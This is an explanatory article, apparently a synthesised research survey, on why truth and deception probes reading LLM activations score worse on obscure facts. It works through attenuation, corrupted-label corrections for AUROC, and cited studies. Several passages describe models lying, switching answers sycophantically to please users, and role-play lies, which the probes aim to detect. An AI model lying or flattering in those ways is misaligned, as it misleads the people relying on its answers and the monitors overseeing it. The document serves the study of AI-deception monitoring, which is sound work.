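# Correcting honesty probes for measurement error when a model's knowledge is uncertain

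## What does an honesty probe measure, and what is attenuation?

An honesty probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a large language model. Honesty probes include truth probes, which score whether the model treats a statement as true, and deception probes, which score whether the model is lying. Probes add very little computation to running a model, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes them as a standard tool for monitoring models in real time.

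*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that truth probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, scored lower on obscure facts than on common ones. AUROC, on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.989 on 45 pairs of common facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and 0.854 on 250 pairs from CounterFact, a public collection with many obscure entries. The lower score could mean that the model holds less information about the obscure facts, or that it holds the information but the probe measures it poorly. The model completed only 32% of a sample of CounterFact prompts correctly. The paper concludes that the signal for unknown facts is weaker and more diffuse, and denies that the overlap between true and false statements is measurement noise. That may be right, but the two AUROC values cannot establish it, because they come from probes fitted separately to each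 set of facts, and because AUROC alone cannot distinguish a weaker signal from a noisier measurement.

### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and computes 1,536 activations per token at each one. To probe a statement, a researcher usually picks one layer and copies the activations at the last token, often the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested which activations to probe by copying activations from one prompt into another. Swaps at the end of the statement and at its closing punctuation were among those that shifted the model's output between "true" and "false".

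Call the copied list h. A linear probe turns it into one number:

score = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the products and adds a constant b. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score is the statement's position along that direction.

To fit the probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels and records h for each. The simplest method sets w to the average h over the true statements minus the average over the false ones. Logistic regression instead finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable. The two methods can produce different directions, so a probe score depends on the fitting method as well as on the model. If another feature, such as the sentence's topic, overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression adjusts w to reduce the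 interference. The difference of means doesn't correct for this unless the researcher multiplies it by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which reduces the weight on directions where the activations vary widely. Marks and Tegmark found the two methods about equally accurate on larger models, but the difference of means usually had more influence on the model's answers when they added it to the activations or subtracted it.

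Serious work on truth probes began with Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They trained a small neural network on activations from five topics and tested it on a sixth, where its average accuracy was 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Marks and Tegmark then used linear probes and simple statements whose truth or falsity the models very likely knew. Their probe trained on number comparisons classified Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. A recent recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), supports the claim that such probes detect more than wording. On one of the transfer tests, the probes scored 0.96 and 0.99, while a classifier given only the words scored 0.50.

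### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. For a truth probe, the positives are the true statements. If three true statements score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and three false ones score 0.9, −0.2 and −1.1, the true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs. The exception is 0.3 against 0.9, so AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. If the true statements instead score 0.8, 0.5 and −0.3, and the false ones 0.6, 0.1 and −0.5, the true statement scores higher in six of the nine pairs, and AUROC is 0.67.

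AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying all six by ten leaves it unchanged. It therefore has no units, and it depends on how far apart the two classes lie relative to how widely each one spreads. If the scores of true and false statements follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.95 requires the two averages to lie 2.33 standard deviations apart, and 0.77 requires 1.05. AUROC could have fallen from 0.95 to 0.77 because the distance between the averages shrank to 45% of its former size while the spread stayed the same, or because the spread grew to 2.2 times its former size while the distance stayed the same. A fall in AUROC therefore cannot by itself show that a model represents obscure facts more faintly.

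### True, believed, or a lie

Azaria and Mitchell labelled their sentences by whether they were true, but wrote about what the model "believes" and put lying in their paper's title. Truth, belief and lying are separate targets for a probe. The difference between them hardly shows for well-known facts, but it matters a great deal for poorly known ones.

A statement's world label records whether it is true in fact, as determined independently of the model from a source such as a map or reference table. Its belief label records whether the model treats the statement as true, as far as a stated test can show. "Belief" here implies nothing about inner experience. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) gives the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label this false, but nobody knows in advance how a given model would label it,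 and Bissau may never have appeared in the model's training data.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) define a lie as a false statement that the model makes while believing it to be false. If a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", it is mistaken but not lying. Similarly, *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty under pressure, treats accuracy as the match between a model's beliefs and the facts, and honesty as the match between its statements and its beliefs. If the model that believes the capital is Sydney answers "Canberra" to mislead someone, its answer is true but dishonest. Definitions differ over whether that answer is a lie. Cooney and colleagues require the statement to be false, whereas a definition from the philosopher Don Fallis, which von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie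 Detectors*, requires only that the speaker believes it false.

It can also be unclear whether a model trained to say false things is lying. A model that has learned to call the sky green might have come to believe it, or it might produce the words as a reflex, without internally representing them as false. Cooney and colleagues point out that there is a lie to detect only if the model still believes the sky is blue, and they found limited evidence of such beliefs in seven families of existing trained models. Role-play also makes lies harder to label. When a user asks a model to play a flat-earther, the model will say that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because they compare it with what the model says consistently as a plain helpful assistant. A different baseline would change the label even though the model's activations would be the same.

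A probe that does well on one target can fail on another, so a probe that separates true statements from false ones may not detect lies. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, recorded a model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a note that the user had relevant expertise and preferred a different answer. They collected the cases where the model switched. Probes they had trained on ordinary true and false statements scored above 0.95 on statements of the same kind but about 0.55 on these switches.

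Many evaluations discard the facts on which the targets would differ. Von Klinski and colleagues drop questions that the plain assistant gets wrong, and in their tests of prompted lying, Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Wu and Wei sampled subjects across levels of fame for their truth dataset, but for their test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) they kept only facts that a small model judged correctly, about one pair in eight. This filtering suits a study of lying because it leaves fewer honest errors among the lies. However, a strong result on such a test is little evidence of how well a probe works on facts the model barely knows.

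### A noisy reading in everyday terms

Measurement error is the difference between a reading and the quantity it was meant to measure. For example, suppose a clinic wants to tell which patients take a drug, using blood pressure alone. The drug lowers pressure by 10 mmHg on average, and within each group the patients' long-run pressures have a standard deviation of 8 mmHg. If these pressures again follow bell curves, a clinic that knew every patient's long-run pressure would reach an AUROC of about 0.81.

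In practice, a nurse takes one reading per patient, and a flight of stairs or a cup of coffee shifts each reading up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. Over many patients these errors cancel, so the averages of the two groups still differ by 10 mmHg. But the standard deviation within each group rises from 8 to almost 13 mmHg, and AUROC drops to 0.71. This drop is an example of attenuation, in which random measurement error shrinks a measured association towards zero, or AUROC towards 0.5. The psychologist Charles Spearman described the effect for correlations in 1904. Its strength depends on the reliability of the readings, which is the share of their variance that would reappear if the nurse measured everyone again. Here, reliability within each group is only 39%.

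A second clinic has a perfect monitor but a weaker drug, which lowers pressure by about 6.2 mmHg. Its AUROC is also 0.71, so AUROC alone can't show whether the drug is weak or the monitor is noisy. Repeated readings can show which it is. In the clinic with the noisy monitor, two readings of the same patient often disagree, and averaging four readings raises AUROC to about 0.77. In the second clinic, the second reading matches the first, so averaging doesn't improve AUROC.

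For a probe, each fact corresponds to a patient, and each wording of the fact gives one reading. Readings meant to measure the same thing are called replicates. A statistician can estimate reliability from how closely the replicates agree, then use it to estimate what the association would have been without the noise. This correction, called disattenuation, addresses only random error. A monitor that reads 5 mmHg too high for everyone doesn't change AUROC, but one that reads too high only for patients on the drug shrinks the difference between the groups every time, so repeated readings won't reveal the error. Probes can have the same problem, for instance if they respond to how common a phrase is instead of whether it is true.

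### Four explanations for the same fall

The truth probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.77 could have done so for four different reasons, and each calls for a different response.

One possible explanation is that the model may encode the truth of an obscure fact only faintly, so that true and false statements lie closer together along any direction a probe could use. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) gives this some indirect support. It studied how models encode relations between names, such as the one from France to Paris, rather than truth. It found that how cleanly a linear pattern forms is strongly correlated with how often the two names occur together in the training text. If this explanation holds, reading the same activations more carefully would help only a little.

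The alternative is that the signal is strong but the probe reads it poorly. There is good evidence that probes can lose a lot. Wu and Wei varied only the number of labelled examples used to fit the probe, and with few labels every model scored near chance. To get halfway from chance to its best performance, the probe needed 8,200 labels on their smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 240 on their largest (72 billion). The form of the probe matters too. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that non-linear probes beat every linear one on three small models, so a linear probe could not reach some of the information. A badly fitted probe repeats many of its mistakes on every reading, so not all of this loss is random error in the sense of the blood pressure example. The "weaker and more diffuse" signal that Vicidomini describes does not fit neatly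 into either explanation. On CounterFact, a single direction scored 0.792 and a full linear probe scored 0.854 on the same activations, so the single direction missed at least some information that the model had.

The model may also hold a clear but false belief. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes errors that come from strong associations. Barack Obama and Chicago appear together so often that a model may name Chicago as his birthplace, by much the same internal process that gives it correct facts. A probe that read the model's belief perfectly would then score the false statement high. Scoring the probe against the world label would count this as a probe failure, when it is the label that needs correcting. A modest number of such cases is enough to produce the puzzle. Suppose each true statement is compared only with the false version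 of the same fact, and the probe ranks the pair according to the model's belief 95% of the time. If the model believes the false version of one fact in five, the probe ranks the true statement higher in 77% of pairs.

Finally, the model may have no belief about the fact. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects by Wikipedia page views. For the least viewed subjects, 94% of one model's answers were errors that did not draw on any strong association with the subject, and 5% were correct. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that a probe needs a third verdict, "neither", for such cases, and they created statements about invented places to train it. A two-way probe must still score these statements, and a middling score could mean that the model is unsure or that the probe discriminates poorly. A probe may be able to detect missing knowledge directly. In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026),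 before the model generated any text, a linear probe distinguished questions it could answer from questions it could not, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95 across three models.

If the model knew 60% of the obscure facts as well as it knows the famous ones and knew nothing about the rest, the true statement would again win the pairwise comparison 77% of the time. A better truth probe could not recover the 40% that the model doesn't know. The problem is more basic for a deception probe, because under the definition Cooney and colleagues use, a model cannot lie about something on which it has no belief.

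## How do probes behave on facts a model knows poorly?

Researchers test probes on poorly known facts with two tasks. In the first, they write a statement, such as "The city of Surat is located in India", and check whether the probe's score matches the statement's truth. In the second, the model answers a question in its own words, and the probe has to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If a model knows nothing about a city, true and false statements about it should get similar scores, so AUROC on the first task falls. If the model has to name the father of a person it knows nothing about, it usually guesses wrong, and a probe can often detect that it is guessing. AUROC on the second task can therefore be high because the model knows so little.

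### Judging a given statement

Truth probes tend to score lower on subjects the model knows less well. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) paired each question in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with one of its candidate answers. They then used a small neural network to score, from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, whether the answer was right. In marketing, where the model answered 90% of the exam questions correctly, the probe's AUROC was 0.91. In college mathematics, where the model answered 33% correctly and guessing would yield 25%, the AUROC was 0.52.

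Across all 57 subjects, accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.82, and AUROC is about 0.05 higher for every ten percentage points of accuracy. Both figures are illustrative and were calculated from one model's rounded results. Many of the weakest subjects are in mathematics and physics, where the model must calculate as well as remember. But virology, which depends mostly on recall, was also low on both measures, with 51% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.59.

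The main experiment in the same paper varied the wording instead of the facts. Haller and colleagues added typing errors or stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of the film character Yoda, negated them, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested a fresh probe on each version, so a low score could not come from applying a probe to a wording it had never met. To measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model, they used perplexity, which for a text of N tokens is

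perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens))

Text has a perplexity of 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and less expected text has a higher perplexity. For one model whose training text is public, versions with higher perplexity tended to contain phrases that were rarer in that text.

On simple true and false statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as perplexity rose, for both linear and non-linear probes. The same happened when the researchers asked the model directly whether each statement was correct instead of using a probe. They summarised each decline as the slope of a regression line, which was −0.43 for the non-linear probe on the simple statements and −1.76 on MMLU. They call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor cannot go below −1, and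 theirs reach −5.30, so the slopes are only a rough guide to which declines were steeper. The largest model in the study, the 70-billion-parameter Llama, had the steepest decline on the simple statements, at −1.53. Translation also lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so perplexity does not explain every drop.

Missing knowledge can't easily explain this decline. When Haller and colleagues kept only the MMLU questions the model answered correctly in the ordinary exam, AUROC was higher, but it fell about as steeply with rewording as on the full set (slopes of −0.67 and −0.53). Some of those correct answers were presumably lucky guesses, but most must reflect something the model knew.

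Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representations of knowledge are shallow and tied to familiar phrasing, but their results are also compatible with noisier measurement. Typing errors and stray punctuation add variation to the activations that is unrelated to truth, which could lower AUROC. The researchers also chose the best layer using the original wording and kept it for all the others, which puts the reworded statements at a disadvantage. Several wordings of one fact could serve as replicates, but a separate AUROC for each wording doesn't show how closely the scores for the same fact agree.

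### A third verdict for unknown statements

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad needed statements that no model could have learned to train and test a probe that can label statements "neither". They generated names of cities, countries, drugs, diseases and words by recombining short letter sequences from real ones. They discarded any name that appeared in databases or dictionaries, and any place name or medical term that appeared in web searches. One of the resulting statements is "The city of Staakess is located in Soldovadago".

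The first test used conformal prediction to let ordinary two-way probes abstain. This method uses held-out labelled statements to decide which labels to keep for each new statement, so that the kept set contains the right label at least 90% of the time on average. The probe abstains if the set is empty or contains both labels. A probe that had isolated truth should have abstained on the invented statements, but a difference-of-means probe on Llama-3-8B labelled most of the invented city statements true or false. A confident score is therefore poor evidence that the model has any belief about the statement.

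Their own probe, sAwMIL (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning), differs from an ordinary probe in two ways. It has three classes, and it reads every token instead of only the last one. The difficulty with reading every token is that most tokens in a true statement carry no information about its truth. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", nothing is settled before "Latvia". Training therefore has three stages:

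1. The method treats the tokens of each statement as a bag. To train a detector of true statements, it assumes that a true statement's bag contains at least one token that signals truth, and that the other bags contain none. It then fits a support vector machine, a linear classifier that leaves the widest possible margin between two classes. If one token in a bag of n should score +1 and the rest −1, their average is (2 − n)/n, so the method asks only that the bag's average reach this value. For ten tokens, that is −0.8.
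2. It scores each token in the true statements with this classifier. The highest-scoring tokens become positive examples, provided they fall in the part of the sentence that settles its truth, such as "Latvia". All other tokens become negative examples.
3. It discards the bags and fits an ordinary support vector machine to the individual tokens with their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad repeated this procedure to detect false statements and "neither" statements. If the three detectors give adjusted scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, the probability of class k is exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃)). Conformal prediction then determines when the combined probe should abstain.

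The tests of the sAwMIL probe covered 16 open models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters and measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for random guessing. Without abstention, the probe averaged 0.96 on city locations, 0.87 on word definitions and 0.79 on drug indications when it was trained on the same kind of statement. When trained only on city locations, it averaged 0.63 on definitions and 0.62 on drug indications. sAwMIL beat a three-class probe trained on the last token alone in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low for truth without scoring high for falsehood.

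A two-way probe's score of 0.5 can come from an uncertain model or a weak probe. Rescaling the raw score to lie between 0 and 1 doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the result still isn't a calibrated probability, meaning one that matches how often the verdict is right. The third class helps by separating a clear "neither" from a statement on which all three detectors give middling scores, but the middling scores remain ambiguous. Conformal prediction doesn't resolve them, because it guarantees only how often the kept set contains the dataset's label, and a weak probe can meet that guarantee by keeping more labels. A set that contains both "true" and "false" therefore doesn't show whether the doubt comes from the model or the probe.

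Invented names are also an imperfect substitute for real facts that a model knows poorly. A model may have partly learned an obscure drug's use from a few mentions in its training data, which can't happen with an invented drug. A "neither" detector trained on invented names might respond to unfamiliar names in general, including those in obscure facts that the model does know. The real statements are of little use for testing this, because the selection favoured familiar names. Half of the 1,400 cities were the most populous available, and the researchers removed drugs and diseases whose names never appeared in a large collection of word frequencies. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the substitutes need more validation, and suggest using facts from after a model's training period.

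### What happens when invented facts count as true

The same kinds of statement can show how much a probe's classifications depend on which statements are labelled true in training. In *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of 16 models once and fitted a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else. They then moved the invented statements into the true class, refitted the probe, and counted how many classifications of held-out true statements changed. They did the same with familiar fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and with random numbers that imitated activations. They also repeated the experiment with a difference-of-means probe.

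| Probe | What the researchers relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sAwMIL | Invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| sAwMIL | Familiar fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| sAwMIL | Random numbers | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |
| Difference of means | Invented names | 1.1% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| Difference of means | Familiar fiction | 23.9% | 48.0% | 17.0% |
| Difference of means | Random numbers | 1.5% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

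The percentages are the shares of verdicts that changed. (For fiction in the definitions set, the paper's counts give 9.0% instead of 8.2%.) With sAwMIL, relabelling fiction changed about as small a share of verdicts as relabelling random numbers, while relabelling invented names changed a much larger share.

The models' activations stayed the same throughout these changes, but the results do show where the invented statements lie within them. Dies and colleagues measured the distances between kinds of statement in the activations. For cities, the distance from the true statements was 0.40 for false statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fiction. The models therefore represented claims about unknown places much like ordinary factual claims. To group the invented statements with the true ones while excluding the nearby false ones, a probe has to turn its boundary a long way. Fiction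 lies far from both the true and the false statements, so the probe can include it with little change to the boundary.

The size of the effect also depends on the probe. According to the paper's counts, the original sAwMIL probe recognised 94% of true city statements but only 70% of true definitions, so many definitions probably already lay near the boundary. After the relabelling, the figure for true definitions fell to 45%. The definitions set also contained more invented statements than true ones (3,500 against 2,469), but this can't be the main reason for the drop, because the 2,448 fictional definitions had a much smaller effect.

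The pattern reverses with the difference-of-means probe. Fiction becomes the most disruptive material, and definitions are no longer the least stable set. Dies and colleagues attribute this to the probe's reliance on class averages, which a distant group of fictional statements can shift a lot. This explanation is reasonable, but it weakens their claim that the changes under sAwMIL must reflect genuine weaknesses in the model's representation of truth because the activations were fixed. Fixed activations rule out a change in the model but not an effect of the fitting method, and the two methods gave opposite results on the same activations. Dies and colleagues also note that a large turn of the boundary may reflect either weak separation or widely dispersed activations, an ambiguity that also affects a fall in AUROC.

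### Judging the model's own answer

Early work found that probes were sometimes right when the model's own answer was wrong, and some researchers compared this to lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such disagreements in two very old models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared the answer the model gave the higher probability with a linear probe's prediction, and sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. Most disagreements occurred where the probe or the model's output was uncertain. Cases that earlier work would have called deception, where the probe was confidently right and the output was confidently wrong, were common in only one of three datasets, a set of crowd-written claims called CREAK.

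Even there, lying is a doubtful explanation. The models' own answers on CREAK were right only 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance, and Liu and colleagues thought better prompts would probably change the results. They found that the probes did better largely because they were better calibrated, while the outputs were often far more confident than their accuracy justified. A weighted average of the probe's and the output's probabilities, with the weight tuned on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six cases, so the outputs contained some information that the probe's lacked.

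Cheang and colleagues went further by sorting wrong answers by how the model produced them. They wrote 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. Llama-3-8B answered 3,506 correctly, or 29%. To complete "The name of the father of [person] is", a model normally has to carry information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. It does this through attention, which lets later tokens draw on earlier ones.

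The researchers blocked attention from the name and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. They classed a wrong answer as an associated hallucination if its divergence was larger than the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated hallucination if it was smaller. An associated hallucination is an error that draws on something the model has linked to the person. Llama-3-8B produced 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors, and Mistral-7B produced 1,284 associated and 7,655 unassociated errors.

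Associated errors are mainly a problem with people the model has learned something about. For the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, nearly all of Llama's answers were unassociated errors and only 1% were associated errors. For those with the most page views, 52% of answers were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors.

Cheang and colleagues then trained detectors to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. The table gives AUROC for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five random splits.

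| What the detector reads | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views reached 0.87 on unassociated errors without using the model, so much of the probes' success on these errors could come from recognising obscure people. No method worked well on associated errors. Sampling five answers to the same prompt and checking whether they agreed reached only 0.62.

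Given these numbers, detecting wrong answers can get easier as the model knows less. Suppose a single probe had an AUROC of 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.69 on associated ones, however famous the person was. Its AUROC over all errors would be the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind is. That gives 0.86 for the most viewed people and 0.93 for the least viewed. This assumption is generous, because Cheang and colleagues trained a separate probe for each kind of error, and training on a mixture lowered AUROC on unassociated errors from about 0.9 to about 0.8. Still, a study of the model's own answers could correctly find that probes work better on obscure facts, while a study of statements given to the model correctly found the opposite.

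An experiment with refusals suggests that the probes' low scores on associated errors were not due to the probes being too simple. Cheang and colleagues fine-tuned the model to decline questions on which it would make an associated error and to keep its correct answers. The model then declined only 33% of new questions that would lead to associated errors. The same training on unassociated errors produced an 82% refusal rate on new ones. Fine-tuning adjusts every layer of the model and can use far more information than a linear probe, yet the fine-tuned model still had difficulty distinguishing associated errors from correct answers.

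Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, rather than whether its answer is true. This need not be a failure for an honesty probe. If the model holds a wrong answer in the same way as a right one, a perfect belief probe would score both high, and its AUROC for separating them would be 0.5. The model may have no belief at all behind unassociated errors, so the same probe would score these below correct answers, and its AUROC would be high. A detector of recall would produce much the same pattern, so these data can't show which of the two the researchers built.

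It is less clear that the model holds associated errors as beliefs. In favour of this, its activations at the end of the prompt overlapped heavily for associated errors and correct answers, while unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. But an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, so associated errors and correct answers still differ somewhat.

The blocking test also measures how much an answer depends on the name, which is not the same as belief. A model asked to name a person's father could copy the surname and guess a common first name. Blocking the name would change that answer a great deal, even though the model had no belief about who the father was. The test can also miss false beliefs, because the cut-off is the average for correct answers. Some correct answers must fall below it, and a false belief that depended on the name equally little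 would count as unassociated. The division into associated and unassociated errors is therefore only a rough guide to which wrong answers the model believes.

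## How much do labels that disagree with the model's beliefs lower a probe's score?

A truth probe can rank statements almost perfectly by what a model believes and still get a mediocre AUROC, because researchers usually grade it against world labels, which record whether the statements are true. Statisticians study this as a problem of corrupted labels, where the world label is an error-prone stand-in for the hidden belief label.

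### The rule for AUROC

Suppose for now that the model either believes or disbelieves each statement. Let p be the share of true statements that it believes, q the share of false statements that it believes, and A the probe's AUROC against the belief labels. The difference p − q is 1 if the model's beliefs all match the facts, and 0 if it believes true and false statements equally often.

The observed AUROC is the chance that a random world-true statement scores above a random world-false one. Such pairs come in four kinds:

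| Believes the true statement | Believes the false statement | Share of pairs | Chance that the true statement scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | p(1 − q) | A |
| Yes | Yes | pq | ½ |
| No | No | (1 − p)(1 − q) | ½ |
| No | Yes | (1 − p)q | 1 − A |

If the model believes both statements, or neither, their scores don't differ systematically, so each scores higher half the time. In the last row, the model believes only the false statement, so the true one scores higher with probability 1 − A.

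Multiplying each share by its chance and adding up the rows gives the observed AUROC. Subtracting ½ from every chance removes the two middle rows and leaves

observed AUROC − ½ = p(1 − q)(A − ½) − (1 − p)q(A − ½) = (p − q)(A − ½)

The mismatch therefore shrinks the probe's lead over chance to p − q times its original size. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proved this rule for corrupted labels in general, and *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved it by counting the same four kinds of pair.

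Suppose a probe has A = 0.95 and the model believes 80% of the true statements (p = 0.8) and 20% of the false ones (q = 0.2). The rows of the table contribute 0.608, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.002, so the observed AUROC is 0.77. For a given A, the result depends only on the difference between p and q, so a model with p = 0.9 and q = 0.3 would give the same AUROC.

### The rule for balanced accuracy

Some studies set a cut-off and report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of true statements the probe accepts and the share of false statements it rejects. Let a be the share of believed statements that score above the cut-off, and b the share of disbelieved statements that do. The probe then accepts pa + (1 − p)b of the world-true statements and qa + (1 − q)b of the world-false ones. The difference between these is (p − q)(a − b). Balanced accuracy equals ½ plus half of this difference,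 so

observed balanced accuracy − ½ = (p − q)(balanced accuracy against beliefs − ½)

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a probe with 90% balanced accuracy against the model's beliefs has 74% against the facts. The rule holds at every cut-off, so the best cut-off for the world labels is also the best one for the beliefs. Menon and colleagues showed that this is not true of ordinary accuracy in general.

Both rules use the share of true statements that the model believes, which is easy to confuse with the share of the model's beliefs that are true. Suppose that 90% of what a model believes is true and 90% of what it disbelieves is false. If it believes half of the statements, p − q is 0.8. If it believes only one in ten, with the same percentages, p is 0.5, q is about 0.01, and p − q is 0.49. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* found the same effect when it simulated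 the grading of classifiers against imperfect reference data. In those simulations, Youden's J, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, was always too low and varied with how common the positive class was.

### Correcting an observed score

Turning the rule round gives an estimate of the AUROC against beliefs:

A = ½ + (observed AUROC − ½) / (p − q)

The answer is sensitive to p − q. For an observed AUROC of 0.77, it moves as follows:

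| p − q | Corrected AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.04 (impossible) |

A corrected AUROC above 1 means that the estimate of p − q is too low, that the observed AUROC is too high by chance, or that one of the rule's assumptions is false. The correction also magnifies sampling error. At p − q = 0.6, a margin of error of 0.03 on the observed AUROC becomes 0.05 on the corrected one.

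The error in p and q is often larger. If a study estimated p = 0.8 and q = 0.2 from 100 true and 100 false statements, the 95% interval for p − q would run from about 0.49 to 0.71. The corrected AUROC could then be anywhere from 0.88 to the maximum of 1, even if the observed 0.77 were exact. With 1,000 statements of each kind, the range would narrow to 0.93 to 0.98.

A cautious study could report only the lower end. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach for classifiers that must keep the more serious of two errors below a limit. It found that even unbiased estimates of the label error did not keep the more serious error below the limit reliably enough, so its method starts from a deliberately low estimate. For a probe, underestimating the mismatch means using the largest plausible p − q, which here gives an AUROC of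 at least 0.88.

A study cannot estimate p − q from the scores and world labels alone. An observed 0.77 could come from a probe with A = 0.95 and p − q = 0.6, or from one with A = 0.77 and a model whose beliefs are all correct. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama, 2021), a review, notes that the error rates cannot be recovered from corrupted data alone without a restrictive extra condition. A study therefore needs separate evidence of what the model believes, such as its answers to the same question in several wordings.

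### Statements on which the model has no belief

Statements on which the model has no belief form a third group. Suppose the model has no belief about half of the true statements and half of the false ones, and all its other beliefs are correct. Suppose the scores in the three groups follow bell curves of equal width. With A = 0.95, the average scores for believed and disbelieved statements are 2.33 standard deviations apart. If the average for statements without a belief is midway between them, it is 1.16 standard deviations from each.

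- In a quarter of the pairs, the model believes the true statement and disbelieves the false one. The true statement wins 95% of these.
- In half of the pairs, it has a belief about only one of the two statements. The true statement wins 79% of these.
- In the remaining quarter, it has no belief about either, and the true statement wins 50%.

The observed AUROC is 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.79 + 0.25 × 0.5, or about 0.76. More generally, if u is the share of statements without a belief in each class, and M the true statement's chance of winning a mixed pair, then

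observed AUROC = (1 − u)²A + 2u(1 − u)M + u²/2

This result is almost the same as the 0.77 that false beliefs produced, although here the model has no false beliefs. A researcher who assigned a belief label to each unknown statement by coin toss would get p = 0.75 and q = 0.25, and the two-way correction would return an impossible 1.02.

M depends on how the probe scores statements that mean nothing to the model. Keeping u at one half and A at 0.95, and assuming that unknown true and unknown false statements score alike, the possibilities are wide:

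| Scores of statements without a belief | Observed AUROC |
|---|---|
| All exactly midway | 0.80 |
| Centred midway, with the usual spread | 0.76 |
| Like those of believed statements, disbelieved ones, or any mix of the two | 0.73 |
| All above, or all below, every other statement | 0.61 |

The midway assumption is convenient but doubtful, because the two-way probe that Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested on invented cities behaved more like the case in the third row. The result also depends on how the test pairs statements. If each true statement is compared only with the false version of the same fact, there are no mixed pairs, so the result is 0.73 regardless of how the unknown statements score.

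### When the correction misleads

The two-way rule assumes that p and q are known for the statements tested, and that the score depends on the model's belief and not separately on the world label. Among statements the model believes, the true ones must therefore score no higher on average than the false ones, and the same must hold among those it disbelieves.

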